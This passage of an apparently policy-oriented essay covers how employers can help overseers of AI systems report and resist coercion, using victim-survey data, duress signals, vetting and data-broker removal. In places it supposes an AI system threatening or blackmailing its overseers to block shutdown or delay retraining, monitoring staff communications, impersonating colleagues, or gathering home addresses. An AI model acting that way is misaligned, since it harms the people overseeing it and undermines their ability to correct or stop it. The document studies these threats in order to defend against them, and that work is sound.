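The study also offers weak evidence that victims who comply are less likely to report. Compared with other victims, those who had paid had about 0.4 times the odds of having contacted the police and about 0.24 times the odds of having contacted any other organisation. Only 13 victims had paid, so both differences could be due to chance, but they are consistent with the Mexican firearms study, in which the victims most likely to comply were the least likely to report.

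### Friends and relatives often hear first

In Australia, more ransomware victims told a friend or relative than told the police. Voce and Morgan (2022), in *Help-seeking among Australian ransomware victims*, analysed a national survey of computer users. Of 308 victims, 29 percent had told a friend or relative, 12 percent the national cyber security centre, 10 percent the police and 10 percent their workplace, while 28 percent had told nobody. The survey data do not distinguish attacks at work from attacks at home, so the workplace figure is weak evidence of how often employees report attacks at work to their employers.

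Among victims who had not approached the authorities, 35 percent said they could deal with the attack themselves, the most common reason, and 17 percent said they had not known they could report it. Fear of the person responsible (9 percent) and shame (8 percent) came up more often than in the Dutch survey, perhaps because these respondents could give more than one reason.

The first person a victim tells about a threat can strongly influence how the victim responds. Voce and Morgan note that in earlier results from the same survey, advice was the most common reason victims gave for how they decided whether to pay. Of those who had sought help, 48 percent had gone to only one source. An engineer may therefore consult only her husband, and if he thinks that giving in will make the problem go away, she may give in. Employers can prepare for this by giving families, as well as staff, a number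 to call.

### The hidden figure for extortion

Mexico's household survey has some of the lowest reporting rates for extortion itself. INEGI's *Encuesta Nacional de Victimización y Percepción sobre Seguridad Pública (ENVIPE)* (2025) puts the hidden figure for 2024 at 97.0 percent for extortion and 93.2 percent for all crimes. *Cifra de víctimas de ilícitos baja, pero sigue impunidad* (Hernández, 2026) puts the figure for extortion at about 98 percent in 2025.

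The hidden figure is slightly different from the share of victims who stay silent. It covers crimes that nobody reported and also crimes that somebody reported without prosecutors opening an investigation. Across all crimes, victims reported 9.6 percent and prosecutors opened a file on 70.5 percent of those reports. If prosecutors treated extortion the same way, victims must have reported about

0.030 / 0.705 ≈ 0.043

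or 4 percent of extortions. The true share could be higher if prosecutors were more likely to turn extortion victims away.

Even 4 percent is a poor estimate of how many people in serious danger would report it. Most extortion of Mexican businesses consists of phone calls that the victim can ignore. If the same is true of households, many victims had little reason to report. Victims of crime in general most often said they didn't report because it would waste time (34.6 percent) or because they distrusted the authorities (14.0 percent).

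Extortion victims elsewhere in the region give more varied reasons for not reporting. *Crime Underreporting in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Perez-Vincent, Abril and colleagues, 2024) compared victim surveys from ten countries. Extortion victims mentioned not knowing how to report the crime, having solved the problem themselves, fear of reprisal and fear of the police.

Some of this pessimism is justified. In 39 percent of the investigations that Mexican prosecutors opened, nothing happened. In the Australian survey, 46 percent of the victims who approached the authorities either heard nothing back or learned that nobody would investigate, and only 9 percent of cases led to an arrest, charge or prosecution. Victims who want the offender caught will often be disappointed, but an overseer may have a more achievable aim, because her employer can cancel a permission without knowing who made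 the threat.

### Three stages before a report

Matthijsse and colleagues summarise a model by the criminologists Greenberg and Ruback that divides a victim's decision into three stages. The victim labels the event as a crime, judges how serious it is, and then chooses whether to call the police, find a private solution, reconsider what happened, or do nothing. Distress and other people's opinions can influence every stage. *Determinants of reporting cybercrime* (van de Weijer, Leukfeldt and Bernasco, 2018) traces the model to a 1984 paper.

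An employee who receives a threat from an AI system might mistake it for a malfunction and file a bug report, or assume it is a test, since developers do test models for blackmail. How she classifies the message may affect whether she reports it as a threat. In interviews with 56 victims in England and Wales for the Home Office's *Understanding the cyber crime and fraud victim journey* (2025), those who saw themselves as victims of a crime were more likely to have reported it. This is weak evidence that seeing an incident as a crime leads people to report it, partly because 48 of the 56 had reported the incident to somebody. But employers can easily tell staff that any message linking a demand to a harm counts as a threat, whoever or whatever appears to have sent it.

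At the second stage, the victim may decide that the threat is too minor to mention. Dutch local politicians who had told nobody about aggression or intimidation most often said that it was not serious enough, or that such incidents came with the job. People who work with AI systems see strange outputs all the time, so they could easily take the same view. They are more likely to do so if the demand is modest, such as a one-day delay to retraining.

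The third stage is where fear for a job or a security clearance (permission to handle secret material) has most effect. Let d be the amount by which reporting lowers the chance of the threatened harm H. Let j be the chance that her employer punishes her for what she reveals, and J what the punishment would cost her. If she thinks only of herself, she reports when

d × H > j × J

Suppose H is 100, J is 80 and d is 0.1. She will report only if she puts j, the chance of punishment, below 0.125, so a promise of no penalty is not enough if she thinks it has a 0.2 chance of failing. If her employer can offer protection that raises d to 0.3, she will report as long as j is below 0.375. Protection can thus make up for some distrust of the promise. But if she believes that reporting will provoke the threatener, d is negative and a promise of no penalty cannot persuade her by itself.

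The economic calculation omits victims' emotions. Van de Weijer and colleagues doubt that people under stress and fear can weigh costs and benefits rationally, and they add guilt and shame as reasons for silence. Matthijsse and colleagues, however, found no link between a victim's first emotional reaction and reporting. Their test was limited because they recorded only whether the reaction was negative, as it was for 80 percent of victims, and did not distinguish mild annoyance from terror.

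### Telling an employer is different from telling the police

Police reporting rates don't measure how often victims tell their employer. Someone who would never go to the police may tell a colleague the same day, and if an overseer did this, it could be enough to alert the employer.

The most useful figures come from Dutch local government, where victims of aggression or intimidation were roughly four or five times as likely to report it inside their organisation as outside. *Monitor Integriteit en Veiligheid 2024* (2024) found that 85 percent of affected mayors had discussed it within their organisation, 74 percent had reported it there, and 19 percent had reported it outside. Among affected staff, about half had made an official internal report and one in ten had reported the incident outside.

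| Victims | Reported to own organisation | Reported outside | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch mayors, aggression or intimidation | 74% | 19%, any outside body | *Monitor Integriteit en Veiligheid 2024* |
| Dutch local government staff, aggression or intimidation | about 50% | about 10%, any outside body | *Monitor Integriteit en Veiligheid 2024* |
| Dutch small businesses, ransomware | – | 17.5%, police | Matthijsse and colleagues |
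| Australian computer users, ransomware | 10% | 10%, police | Voce and Morgan |
| Mexican households, extortion | – | about 4%, prosecutors | Calculated from INEGI |

Evidence from British retail is much less encouraging. HRreview's *Shopworkers don´t report the majority of threats and abuse they receive* says that 36 in 100 workers reported receiving threats when representatives of the shopworkers' union Usdaw asked them one to one. The retail industry's own survey, which counts incidents that workers report to managers, found three in 1,000. The ratio of 120 to one surely exaggerates the underreporting, since the union has an interest in the result and the two surveys may cover different workers and periods. Even so, a gap this large suggests that some people who don't tell a manager about threats will tell somebody they trust who asks them directly.

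Office workers may also hesitate to report security problems. ITPro's *‘The worst thing an employee could do’* describes a survey by Cohesity in which 39 percent said they would not tell their security team if they thought they had suffered a cyberattack. Cohesity sells data security products, and the answers again describe what people expect to do. The Dutch ransomware study suggests that actual reporting may be even lower.

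None of these groups closely resembles a blackmailed overseer. A mayor insulted by strangers on social media has nothing to hide from her colleagues, and the strangers usually don't demand that she misuse her office. Staff threatened with violence over a shutdown decision may well behave like the mayors, but those threatened with exposure would probably report less often, because telling anyone at work risks the embarrassment they want to avoid.

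Telling a colleague also achieves little unless the organisation acts. Only about a tenth of Dutch local politicians who had experienced aggression said their organisation had recorded the incident, compared with a quarter of officials. If an engineer tells a teammate about a threat and the teammate only sympathises, the AI system keeps its access.

### Disclosure without penalty

The closest evidence that removing a penalty for reporting makes people report more comes from research on migrants. Perez-Vincent and colleagues reviewed studies of ways to increase crime reporting and found limited evidence overall, but reducing the risk of deportation was one of the few measures with consistently positive results. Reporting a crime can harm the victim even if the offender does not retaliate. A migrant who reports a robbery may draw attention to her immigration status, and an engineer who reports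 blackmail may draw attention to the secret behind it.

An employer's promise should cover both the private matter that gave the threatener leverage and anything the employee did under threat before she came forward. Employees have reason to fear the consequences of what they did under threat, since one of the coerced Northern Bank officials had to stand trial. An employer cannot promise that an employee won't be prosecuted, but it can promise not to dismiss her and to pay for a lawyer.

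An unlimited promise of protection would invite abuse, because an employee who had sold her access could claim she had been threatened. Employers could instead guarantee protection to people who come forward before anyone discovers what they did, and investigate claims made only afterwards. A strict deadline, such as 24 hours, would be a mistake because anyone who missed it would have a reason never to report, even though a report after a week might still allow colleagues to undo the damage.

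Employers can offer confidentiality more easily than many victims may realise, because they do not need to know the secret. They need to know what the threatener demanded, when and how the message arrived, and what the victim has already done. A victim can say that somebody has private photographs of her without showing them to anyone. Employers should explain this in advance, since a person who expects to have to describe an affair to the head of security may never report the threat. They should also admit that a few colleagues must learn enough to reverse anything the victim did because of the threat.

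Workers without embarrassing secrets also fear consequences at work. A survey by Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, found that a third of American workers feared reporting misconduct, according to HR Dive. Reporting someone else's misconduct is different from reporting a threat to oneself, but an employer that has punished staff for reporting misconduct will struggle to convince them that it welcomes reports of threats.

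### A contact outside the line of management

The shopworkers' figures support having somebody other than a manager take reports. A manager writes appraisals and influences promotions, so an employee may worry about what her manager will think of her even if the formal rules protect her. The manager may also be under threat. A contact outside her line of management, such as a staff counsellor or an outside lawyer, avoids both problems, but needs to be able to reach somebody at any hour who can cut off a system's access.

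Staff must also know who the contact is. Many victims in the Home Office interviews had never heard of Action Fraud, the national body for reporting fraud and cyber crime, and saw this as a barrier to reporting. If an employer has a hotline, a web form, an ombudsman and a security desk, a frightened person may not be able to tell which one to use. A single name and number that everyone has seen many times would be better.

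Perez-Vincent and colleagues found that remote reporting increased reports of crimes such as theft by saving victims time. The benefit was less clear for assaults, where victims fear retaliation, especially if the report was not anonymous. A web form alone is therefore unlikely to be enough to get staff to report coercion.

An AI system that threatens an engineer may also be able to read the company's e-mail and chat, so reporting the threat there could alert it. She needs a telephone line or an office that the system cannot monitor, and preferably a contact she has already met, because a capable system could pose on the phone as someone she had never met.

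The threatener may also infer from the employer's response that the overseer has reported the threat. Van de Weijer and colleagues suggest that fear of retaliation may be weaker in cybercrime because offender and victim often do not know each other's identity. But someone who has demanded a particular act from a particular overseer knows whom to suspect if her colleagues reverse it. If there is time, the employer can make the reversal look routine, for example by including it in a wider review of permissions. If the access is dangerous, the employer should cut it off at once and concentrate on protecting her.

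### Help for the employee and her relatives

An employee who is threatened because of her work can reasonably expect her employer to help protect her. The Dutch government took this view in February 2026, when a minister answering questions in parliament about a threatened police employee said that protective measures were primarily the employer's responsibility (Tweede Kamer, *Vragenuur*, 2026). The police were giving the employee social, emotional and legal help as well as security.

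This example from one employer does not show whether such help makes others more willing to report. The compliance formula gives some reason to think it would. An employee whose family can move to a safe address for a few weeks has less reason to give in, because her family is less likely to be harmed if she refuses. In the reporting formula, the same help raises d. A blackmail victim may benefit more from a lawyer who can get images taken down, or from an employer that publicly supports her.

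The employer's offer of support should be specific and should reach relatives before anything happens. A parent who hears only "We will support you" still doesn't know who will collect her children from school tomorrow. The arrangements should cover people whom the threatener may reach as easily as a spouse, including an elderly parent or a partner who lives elsewhere. The employer can do much less for relatives in another country and should say so plainly, because an employee who discovers the limits during a crisis may stop trusting its other promises.

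### Duress signals

A duress signal is an agreed sign that a person acting under threat can use to alert others without the threatener noticing. It might be a harmless phrase in a phone call, or a second password that appears to work normally but alerts the security team. It is most useful when the threatener can watch or listen to the victim, as in a tiger kidnapping, or when an AI system can read her messages. Someone blackmailed anonymously by e-mail can usually just report the threat by phone.

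If an employee enters a duress password to signal that she is being threatened, and the door stays locked or the screen shows an error, the threatener will know that she has raised the alarm. The system should therefore appear to grant what the threatener demanded while limiting its effect, so that the threatener sees her do what she was told.

False alarms are a serious problem. If 200 people sign in on 250 days a year, and one sign-in in 10,000 triggers the duress signal by mistake, there will be five false alarms a year. If real coercion happened once in ten years, only about one alarm in fifty would be real, and a security team could easily learn to ignore them all. The first response to every alarm should be quick and discreet enough to repeat without complaint, such as a call with a prearranged question.

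A duress signal solves only a practical difficulty in reporting a threat. A parent whose child is in danger may still decide that no alarm is worth the risk. The surveys of victims did not ask about duress signals, so they cannot be used to estimate how many frightened people would use one. Staff should agree on their signals in person, because an AI system that can open a document listing them may recognise a signal when somebody uses it.

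### Standing down without blame

An overseer who has reported a threat should usually give up her control authority for a while. Once she can no longer do what the person threatening her wants, there is no point in pressuring her further. The BBC took the same precaution with a reporter after a ransomware gang tried to bribe him, even though he had told his editors about the offer.

Removing a threatened employee from her duties can look like punishment, and colleagues may treat it as a sign of guilt. The employer can reduce this risk by keeping her on full pay, setting a date to review her return and leaving the episode out of her appraisal. It also helps if staff routinely hand over their authority during holidays and rotations, so that an absence doesn't stand out.

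Taking away a threatened employee's powers can help the threatener when the demand is to refrain from acting. If someone threatens an engineer to stop her from ordering a shutdown, removing her power to order one achieves the same result. A system could even threaten its most cautious overseers to get them removed. Someone with the same powers and, ideally, similar judgement should therefore take over immediately, and the employer should still make any decision that was already due.

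### Rehearsal and links to the police

People report threats less often than they intend to, which is a good reason to rehearse reporting. Someone who has already called the right number, spoken to the contact and watched a colleague reverse a test permission has less to work out while frightened. The Bank of Ireland robbery showed that written procedures alone may not be enough.

Rehearsals should include the people who receive reports. In the Home Office interviews, victims' satisfaction depended on empathy, a timely response and the outcome. Employers control the first two, and staff will hear if a colleague's report was met with suspicion or three days of silence. A useful exercise measures the time from the first call until somebody has reversed the coerced act, including on a Sunday night. Employers should announce exercises in advance, because a realistic fake threat could frighten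 staff badly and would teach them to treat the next threat as a drill.

The police can do things that an employer cannot, such as guard a home, obtain records from a phone company or arrest an accomplice. But the survey evidence suggests that many victims doubt the police will help, and that some extortion victims fear the police. An employer can make it easier to go to the police by agreeing on a named officer beforehand and sending someone with the employee to make the report.

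If employers passed every report of a threat to the police, some victims would tell neither. Staff should know in advance which cases the employer must pass to the police, for example because a life is at risk, and in which cases they can decide for themselves whether to involve the police. They will also want to know that the police would put their families' safety before arrests, as the Irish banks' procedures do.

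### Whether vetting keeps people quiet

Vetting means checking an employee's background, finances and relationships before trusting her with sensitive work. Critics argue that intrusive vetting discourages the disclosures an employer most needs. The best-known example is the US government's dismissal of gay employees, which gave blackmailers more leverage.

The argument is persuasive, but it depends on how much vetting finds. Suppose that 20 people in a workforce of 100 have a damaging secret. With a few questions and a promise of no penalty, 12 of them tell the employer, which leaves eight whom somebody could blackmail with a secret their employer does not know. With intrusive vetting and the threat of dismissal, only four volunteer the information. Investigators would have to uncover half of the remaining 16 secrets just to reach the same result. In general, if a share a of these people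 disclose under the gentle approach and b under the intrusive one, vetting leaves fewer secrets only if it finds more than

(a − b) / (1 − b)

of those that people try to hide. Even when the numbers come out equal, the gentle approach is better, because the eight people who still have secrets are less afraid that reporting a threat will end their careers.

Vetting can still find people who are likely to sell their access, and bribery appears to be a more common way of recruiting insiders than coercion. *Strategische Monitor Politie 2026* (2026), advice to the police from the Dutch research institute HCSS, recommends stronger screening and integrity monitoring together with safe, well-known reporting routes. This is a judgement about good practice, and it leaves open whether officers would trust the reporting routes as screening became stricter.

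An employer can probably encourage staff to report threats and still decide on their clearances, if different people handle the reports and the decisions. Staff should also know beforehand which facts would disqualify them. These might reasonably include hidden payments from a foreign government, but should not include an old debt that someone is repaying.

Vetting files can also give a blackmailer leverage, because they gather in one place secrets that would otherwise have to be found one by one. An employer that oversees a powerful AI system should collect no more of this information than it needs and keep it on paper or on computers that no AI system can access.

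## Personal data sold by brokers: its role in threats and how far it can be removed

Strangers can often buy an employee's home address from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data about people who are not its customers. The privacy researcher Justin Sherman wrote in Lawfare in 2024 that a home address can cost as little as $5 or $10. An employer can secure its vetting files but not its employees' addresses, so an engineer may be easy to find even if she has told only her friends and her employer where she lives.

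Deleting the personal data that brokers sell could weaken a threat at its first step, gaining leverage, before anyone makes the threat. How much this helps depends on what the data contributes to a threat and how much of it disappears after a deletion request.

### Addresses and secrets

Some brokers sell data in bulk to companies and governments. *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), a notice from California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, lists the data in circulation as including Social Security numbers, home addresses, precise location, and details of reproductive health, citizenship, union membership and sexual orientation.

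Other brokers let anyone look a person up by name. Consumer Reports' *Data Defense*, a 2024 trial of services that remove such profiles, explains that a profile may include addresses, phone numbers, jobs, supposed relatives, lawsuits, bankruptcies and arrests. Brokers assemble the profiles from public records, commercial sources and social media, and often include wrong or outdated information.

An address or a list of relatives mainly makes a threat of violence believable. In the compliance formula, it raises p, the chance that the harm follows if the victim refuses. Including the victim's address and her children's names may also make a remote threat feel more like one made in person, and Mexican businesses gave in to in-person threats far more often than to remote ones.

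Blackmail depends on a secret, so a bankruptcy that anyone can look up is poor material for it. The secret usually comes from a source other than a data broker, such as a data breach, private messages or a person who knows the victim. But brokers' data can sometimes expose one. Sherman (2021), in *Data Brokers and Sensitive Data on US Individuals*, found brokers openly advertising sensitive data on Americans, including military personnel, and a record of someone's movements could reveal an affair or an illness.

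Because addresses are cheap to buy, including one in a threat is weaker evidence that the sender is serious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 percent of people who send threats are prepared to carry them out, and that 90 percent of those mention the victim's address. If addresses are hard to get and only 5 percent of bluffers mention one, a threat that includes the address has about a 27 percent chance of being serious. If addresses are cheap and 60 percent of bluffers mention one, the chance is about 3 percent. Employees who know how cheaply addresses sell therefore have less reason to panic when they see their own in a message. They should still report it, and evidence that somebody has been near the house is much more serious.

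### Attacks on legislators and judges

In June 2025 a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the Minnesota House of Representatives, and her husband, and tried to kill a state senator and his wife. Public Service Alliance's *Your Address Is a Weapon* reports that investigators found a notebook in the suspect's car with the names and home addresses of more than 45 officials, along with a list of 11 data broker sites.

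The notebook and the list are good evidence that the suspect used brokers to research his targets. The killings may not have depended on brokers, though, because court documents show that Hortman's address was on her campaign website. Legislators sometimes publish their addresses to show constituents that they are accessible.

In July 2020, a lawyer who had appeared in a case before Esther Salas, a federal judge, went to her New Jersey home, killed her son Daniel Anderl and wounded her husband. He had compiled a file on the judge and her family, but the file alone does not show that a broker supplied the address. In 2025, many American judges received home deliveries they had not ordered, some in the name of Salas's dead son. Even without violence, the deliveries made judges aware that a stranger knew where they lived.

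Neither the Minnesota gunman nor the lawyer was trying to coerce anyone, so their attacks cannot show how well an address works as leverage. But the attacks probably make other people's threats more believable, since an official who has read about them knows that some people do attack officials at home.

According to the Public Service Alliance, Rachel Kleinfeld found in a June 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment that nearly 90 percent of American state legislators had experienced threats or attacks between 2021 and 2024. That figure covers threats of every kind, most of which may not have required the target's address. The Alliance says Kleinfeld also names protection against doxxing (publishing someone's private details) as one of the best-documented ways to reduce threats against public servants. The Alliance offers its members discounted data-removal services, though it says it takes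 no referral fees.

*The Data-to-Violence Pipeline*, Sherman's early 2026 study for the Alliance, examined 19 broad state privacy laws and found them overwhelmingly weak at protecting public servants. By June, ITIF's *The State of Privacy* (2026) counted 21 broad state privacy laws. Sherman's review of the laws cannot show how many attacks their weaknesses made possible.

The link is better established for stalking. Sherman (2026), *Dear Chatbots* and Sherman's earlier work describe decades of cases in which abusive people used brokers to find and harm their victims, most often women. These offenders may not need a broker to find a victim's old address, but they need a new source once she has moved to get away from them.

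### Would a determined offender have found the address anyway?

Defenders of data brokers can point out that most of the addresses were already public. This objection is strong in Hortman's case, because her address would have stayed on her own website even if every broker had deleted its record.

The argument that brokers add little risk is weaker for people who do not publish their addresses. Sherman compares a paper record in a government office with the same record on a broker's site. A stranger who wants the paper record has to know roughly where the person lives, visit the building and perhaps wait, whereas the broker's version can be found from anywhere in the country, often with only a name. Most people who oversee AI systems are more like these people than like a legislator who invites constituents to visit.

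The objection also assumes that every offender is determined. Suppose 100 people are angry enough at an official to look for her address, and 60 would give up after five minutes, 30 after an afternoon and 10 never. If finding the address takes a full day, 90 of them will fail. The remaining 10 may be the most dangerous, so deletion could prevent many threats but few murders. Deletion is still useful against coercion, because someone who wants to frighten many people with little effort is likely to move on to an easier target. Would-be kidnappers of bank staff often gave up at a similar stage.

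A tedious search may make a human offender give up, but it will hardly slow an AI system, which can keep searching with almost no effort. A record that exists only on paper, however, stops the system completely unless it can find a person to fetch it. Taking addresses offline might therefore hinder an AI system more than a human offender, while scattering them across more websites would hinder it less.

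An AI system that works inside a company may not need a data broker to find employees' home addresses. Payroll records, emergency contacts and courier bookings all contain them, and these records are more likely to be correct than a broker's profile. If an employer pays to delete its staff's data from hundreds of brokers but gives an AI system access to the personnel database, the deletions protect staff from outsiders but not from that system.

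### Chatbots, and identifying people from their writing

In December 2025 the technology site Futurism tested whether a widely used chatbot would give out the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. According to Sherman, the chatbot gave correct current home addresses for at least 10 of them and current work addresses for four more. Futurism's screenshots show that at least some of the home addresses came from a data broker.

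Even if Futurism chose the names at random, the result from a sample of 33 is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 17 to 47 percent. The low end would still be troubling, because a person who would never pay a broker, or has never heard of one, could get an address for free in a conversation.

Sherman then asked four other chatbots, made by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, for someone's home address without naming anybody. All four refused, but the general question made his test easier to pass than Futurism's. When he asked a second question, two explained where such information can be found. The companies have since replaced the models he used, and a fair comparison would ask all the current models about the same names.

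A chatbot's refusal to give out an address helps against a casual user but offers little protection against an AI system seeking the address for its own purposes, since that system can read a broker's website directly without anyone asking it to.

AI may make more difference to blackmail than to threats of violence. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) showed that language models can identify people who write online under false names. Using only pseudonymous profiles and conversations, the paper's system identified users of the forum Hacker News and people Anthropic had interviewed, with high precision. According to the paper, a dedicated human investigator would need hours to do the same.

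A system with high precision is usually right when it names someone, but it may not be able to name everyone. If it looked at 1,000 accounts, named 100 people and got 90 right, its precision would be 90 percent, but it would have identified only 9 percent of the writers. Someone who has posted rarely and said little about herself may still be safe.

A few successes could be enough for blackmail, though. An engineer may have written years ago about a drinking problem or a breakdown on a forum where nobody knew her. The posts were public, and harmless only because nobody could connect them with her. Lermen and colleagues conclude that this kind of obscurity no longer protects people. A threatener could make the connection without buying data from a broker, and deleting her broker profiles would not remove the posts. A threatener might also identify the wrong person as the writer, which could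 frighten that person nearly as much.

### How much removal services remove

Several companies offer, for a fee, to get brokers to delete people's data. Consumer Reports tested seven of them in 2023 with 32 volunteers in California and New York. Researchers searched for each volunteer on 13 widely used people-search sites. They then assigned 28 volunteers to the services and filled in the deletion forms for the other four themselves. They checked the sites again after a week, a month and four months.

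The removal services took down 117 of 332 profiles, or 35 percent, within four months, and every volunteer who used one still had at least one profile online. Filling in the forms by hand removed about 70 percent, all within a week. Price was a poor guide to how many profiles a service removed. One at $19.99 a year removed 65 percent, one at $249 removed 68 percent, and one at $120 removed 4 percent.

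These differences are rough estimates because each service had only four volunteers. The researchers also gave the services little information and did not answer their follow-up questions, so a more attentive customer might have had better results. The comparison with filling in forms by hand covers only four people and 47 profiles.

*Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, in which 71 people used one of four services for a month. On average, the services removed 48.2 percent of the records they had found for each person, ranging from 23.4 percent for the worst service to 76.6 percent for the best.

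| Method | People | Time allowed | Removed | Basis for the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven removal services | 28 | Four months | 35% | Researchers looked at the sites | Consumer Reports |
| Forms filled in by hand | 4 | Four months | 70% | Researchers looked at the sites | Consumer Reports |
| Four removal services | 71 | 30 days | 48.2% | The services' own status reports | He and colleagues |

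The table does not establish that services improved between the two trials. He and colleagues relied on what the services reported, and counted cases where a service had found no record as successful removals. One of the researchers subscribed to all four services and confirmed that they had removed that researcher's data, which is reassuring but concerns one person. More than three-quarters of the participants were students, who tend to own less property and leave fewer public records than an engineer in her forties.

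The services also found many records about other people. When 25 participants checked, 41.1 percent of the records were about them, 30.7 percent were about someone else, and they could not tell for the rest. If a service lists 100 records and reports removing 48, perhaps only 20 of those removals concern the customer, assuming that it removes the customer's records and other people's at the same rate. A long list of deletions can therefore make people feel much safer than they are.

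For someone trying to hide an address, even a high removal rate may not be enough, because a single remaining profile can reveal it. Consumer Reports found about 12 profiles per volunteer. If each disappears independently with probability m, the chance that none is left is

m¹²

At m = 0.7, the rate for forms filled in by hand, this is 1.4 percent. It rises to 54 percent at m = 0.95 and 89 percent at m = 0.99. In practice, deletions are not independent, since some brokers get their data from others. A profile may also contain an old address. But the calculation shows why removing most of the records can leave a person almost as easy to find as before.

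### Why the data comes back

Deleted profiles sometimes reappear after weeks or months. Consumer Reports did not measure how often, because its researchers stopped checking a profile once it was gone. In an online discussion headed *Consumer Reports*, a member of the team said that profiles do return but most had stayed deleted over the period the team observed. He and his colleagues cite earlier research in which users of look-up sites described removal as a game of whack-a-mole. The Public Service Alliance says that brokers can collect and resell data faster than anyone can remove it. None of these sources reports how often deleted profiles return.

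How often to repeat the deletions would depend heavily on how quickly profiles return. If a deleted profile takes a year to return on average, and is equally likely to return in any month, someone who has it deleted once a year will be exposed about 37 percent of the time. With deletions every three months the figure falls to 12 percent, and with monthly deletions to 4 percent. Someone who has it deleted only once has an 86 percent chance of being listed again within two years.

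Public records are one of the main reasons deleted profiles reappear. Property deeds, court filings and, in some American states, voter lists are open to anyone, so a broker that deletes a profile can collect the same facts again the following month. Many privacy laws make an exception for "publicly available information". *People Search Data Brokers, Stalking, and ‘Publicly Available Information’ Carve-Outs* (Sherman, 2023) criticises this exception because brokers have used such records in ways that enabled years of stalking. House buyers need open records to check who owns a property, and journalists use court files to hold officials to account, but these purposes seldom require letting a stranger type in a name and get an address within seconds.

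State law made no visible difference in the Consumer Reports trial. California already required brokers to respond to deletion requests and New York did not, yet about 36 percent of Californians' profiles disappeared, compared with 43 percent of New Yorkers'. Renters did not do meaningfully better than homeowners, so an employee cannot count on renting to keep her address private.

### Daniel's Law

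New Jersey passed Daniel's Law, named after Judge Salas's son, in November 2020. It lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and some of their relatives demand that a company stop disclosing their home address or unlisted phone number. The company has ten business days to comply, and a court can award at least $1,000 for each violation. In 2022 Congress passed the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act, which protects federal judges and a few other groups.

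The New Jersey law gets its force from the right to sue. In 2024 Atlas Data Privacy sued more than 100 companies, using claims that about 19,000 protected people had assigned to it. A company that had ignored one request from each of these people could have owed $19 million.

The companies replied that an address is a true fact, often taken from a public record, and that punishing them for publishing it violates the constitutional right to free speech. A federal judge in New Jersey rejected this argument in November 2024, and the companies appealed. In August 2025 a federal judge in West Virginia struck down a similar law there. The dispute is about whether such laws regulate speech or protect privacy, and whether they are narrow enough. It is easy to criticise a law as both too strict and too weak when it lets an officer order a company to remove an address that the county still publishes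 online.

After the Minnesota shootings, some state lawmakers set out to regulate brokers, and one proposal was a variation on Daniel's Law, according to Privacy Daily's *Violence Against Minnesota Lawmakers Could Prompt State Regulation, Registry of Data Brokers* (2025). The Public Service Alliance wants states to protect all public servants, require deletion within ten days, cover both brokers and government agencies, and let victims sue. Few AI overseers would benefit, because these protections would cover a government evaluator of AI models but not an engineer at a private developer who may have the power to shut down the same system. Legislators could include such people by basing protection on the risk of the job as well as the employer.

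### California's deletion platform

California has tried a different approach, open to all its residents. On 1 January 2026 it launched the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which lets them send a single free deletion request to every registered data broker. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here* explains that since 1 August, brokers have had to collect these requests at least once every 45 days and delete the data. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) says the whole process can take up to 90 days, so it is best to send the request well before a threat arises.

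By early October, more than 550,000 people had signed up. At least one broker had reported deleting data for 99 percent of them, and at least 100 brokers had done so for 70 percent. *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026) reports more than 600,000 users by late November, with an average of over 200 deletions each.

But these are the brokers' own reports. Tobin (2026) finds in *What the Count Counts* that, under the rules, a broker can correctly report a record as deleted while keeping backup copies, data the person gave it directly and data that the law exempts. Independent audits will not begin until 2028. Tobin works for a privacy start-up, which could gain from doubts about the platform, but he quotes the regulations at length and praises the regulator for publishing any figures at all.

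The average of 200 deletions does not give a removal rate either, because nobody outside the industry knows how many of the more than 650 brokers the platform reaches held a record of a typical user. If 200 did, they have deleted nearly everything they were allowed to delete, but if 400 did, half still hold data. Tobin suggests that the regulator publish how many requests brokers answered in each permitted way, which would help to settle this.

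Brokers have a strong financial reason to comply with deletion requests. Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP Is Now Live* explains that a broker can owe $200 a day for each request it fails to process. A broker that ignored 1,000 people's requests for 30 days could owe $6 million. Fines so far have been much smaller. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* describes a $36,400 fine for a broker that registered late. CalPrivacy has also caught brokers giving false information in their registrations, which is a reason to verify brokers' deletion reports.

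For an overseer, the platform's most important limit is its exemption for public records. It may delete a marketing profile of her shopping habits but leave up a look-up page that shows her address. The platform also misses brokers that have never registered. A study by He and colleagues found that 71.7 percent of the brokers covered by ten removal services were on none of the four state registers that then existed. Only Californians can use the platform, so the parents of an engineer in San Francisco cannot send a request if they live in Ohio.

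### What an employer can do

An employer should start paying for data removal before anyone is threatened, and keep paying. At the prices Consumer Reports found, removal for 50 overseers and four relatives of each would cost between about $5,000 and $62,000 a year. Relatives should be included because a profile often lists them, so a parent's page can lead to a daughter whose own page has been removed. Pressure through relatives is also among the hardest kinds to resist. Each adult should agree to the removal, since it means giving personal details to another company.

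A removal service can become a risk. It needs a person's name, e-mail address and city to find their records, and some services also ask for a date of birth or relatives' names. Several reserve the right to pass customers' data to a buyer if they sell the business. If an employer signs up only the people who can shut down an AI system, it gives the service a list of those people. Offering the subscription to all staff avoids this at moderate cost.

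Staff who live in California should also use the state's deletion platform. It scrambles their details so that state officials cannot read them, and a broker can identify a person only if it already holds matching details. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) says that adding optional details, such as a phone's advertising identifier, can improve the matching. Paying a person to fill in removal forms worked best in the Consumer Reports trial, and is worth doing for the few people-search sites where a profile is easiest to find. Somebody other than the removal service should check the results every few months.

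The employer can do more about information it controls. It can leave overseers' names, photographs and home towns off its website, use the office address on professional registrations, and ask conference organisers not to print personal details. Few people, and no AI systems, need access to home addresses and emergency contacts. Some staff will want public credit for their work, and scientists who have published for years cannot become anonymous, so protecting their addresses is more realistic than hiding their names.

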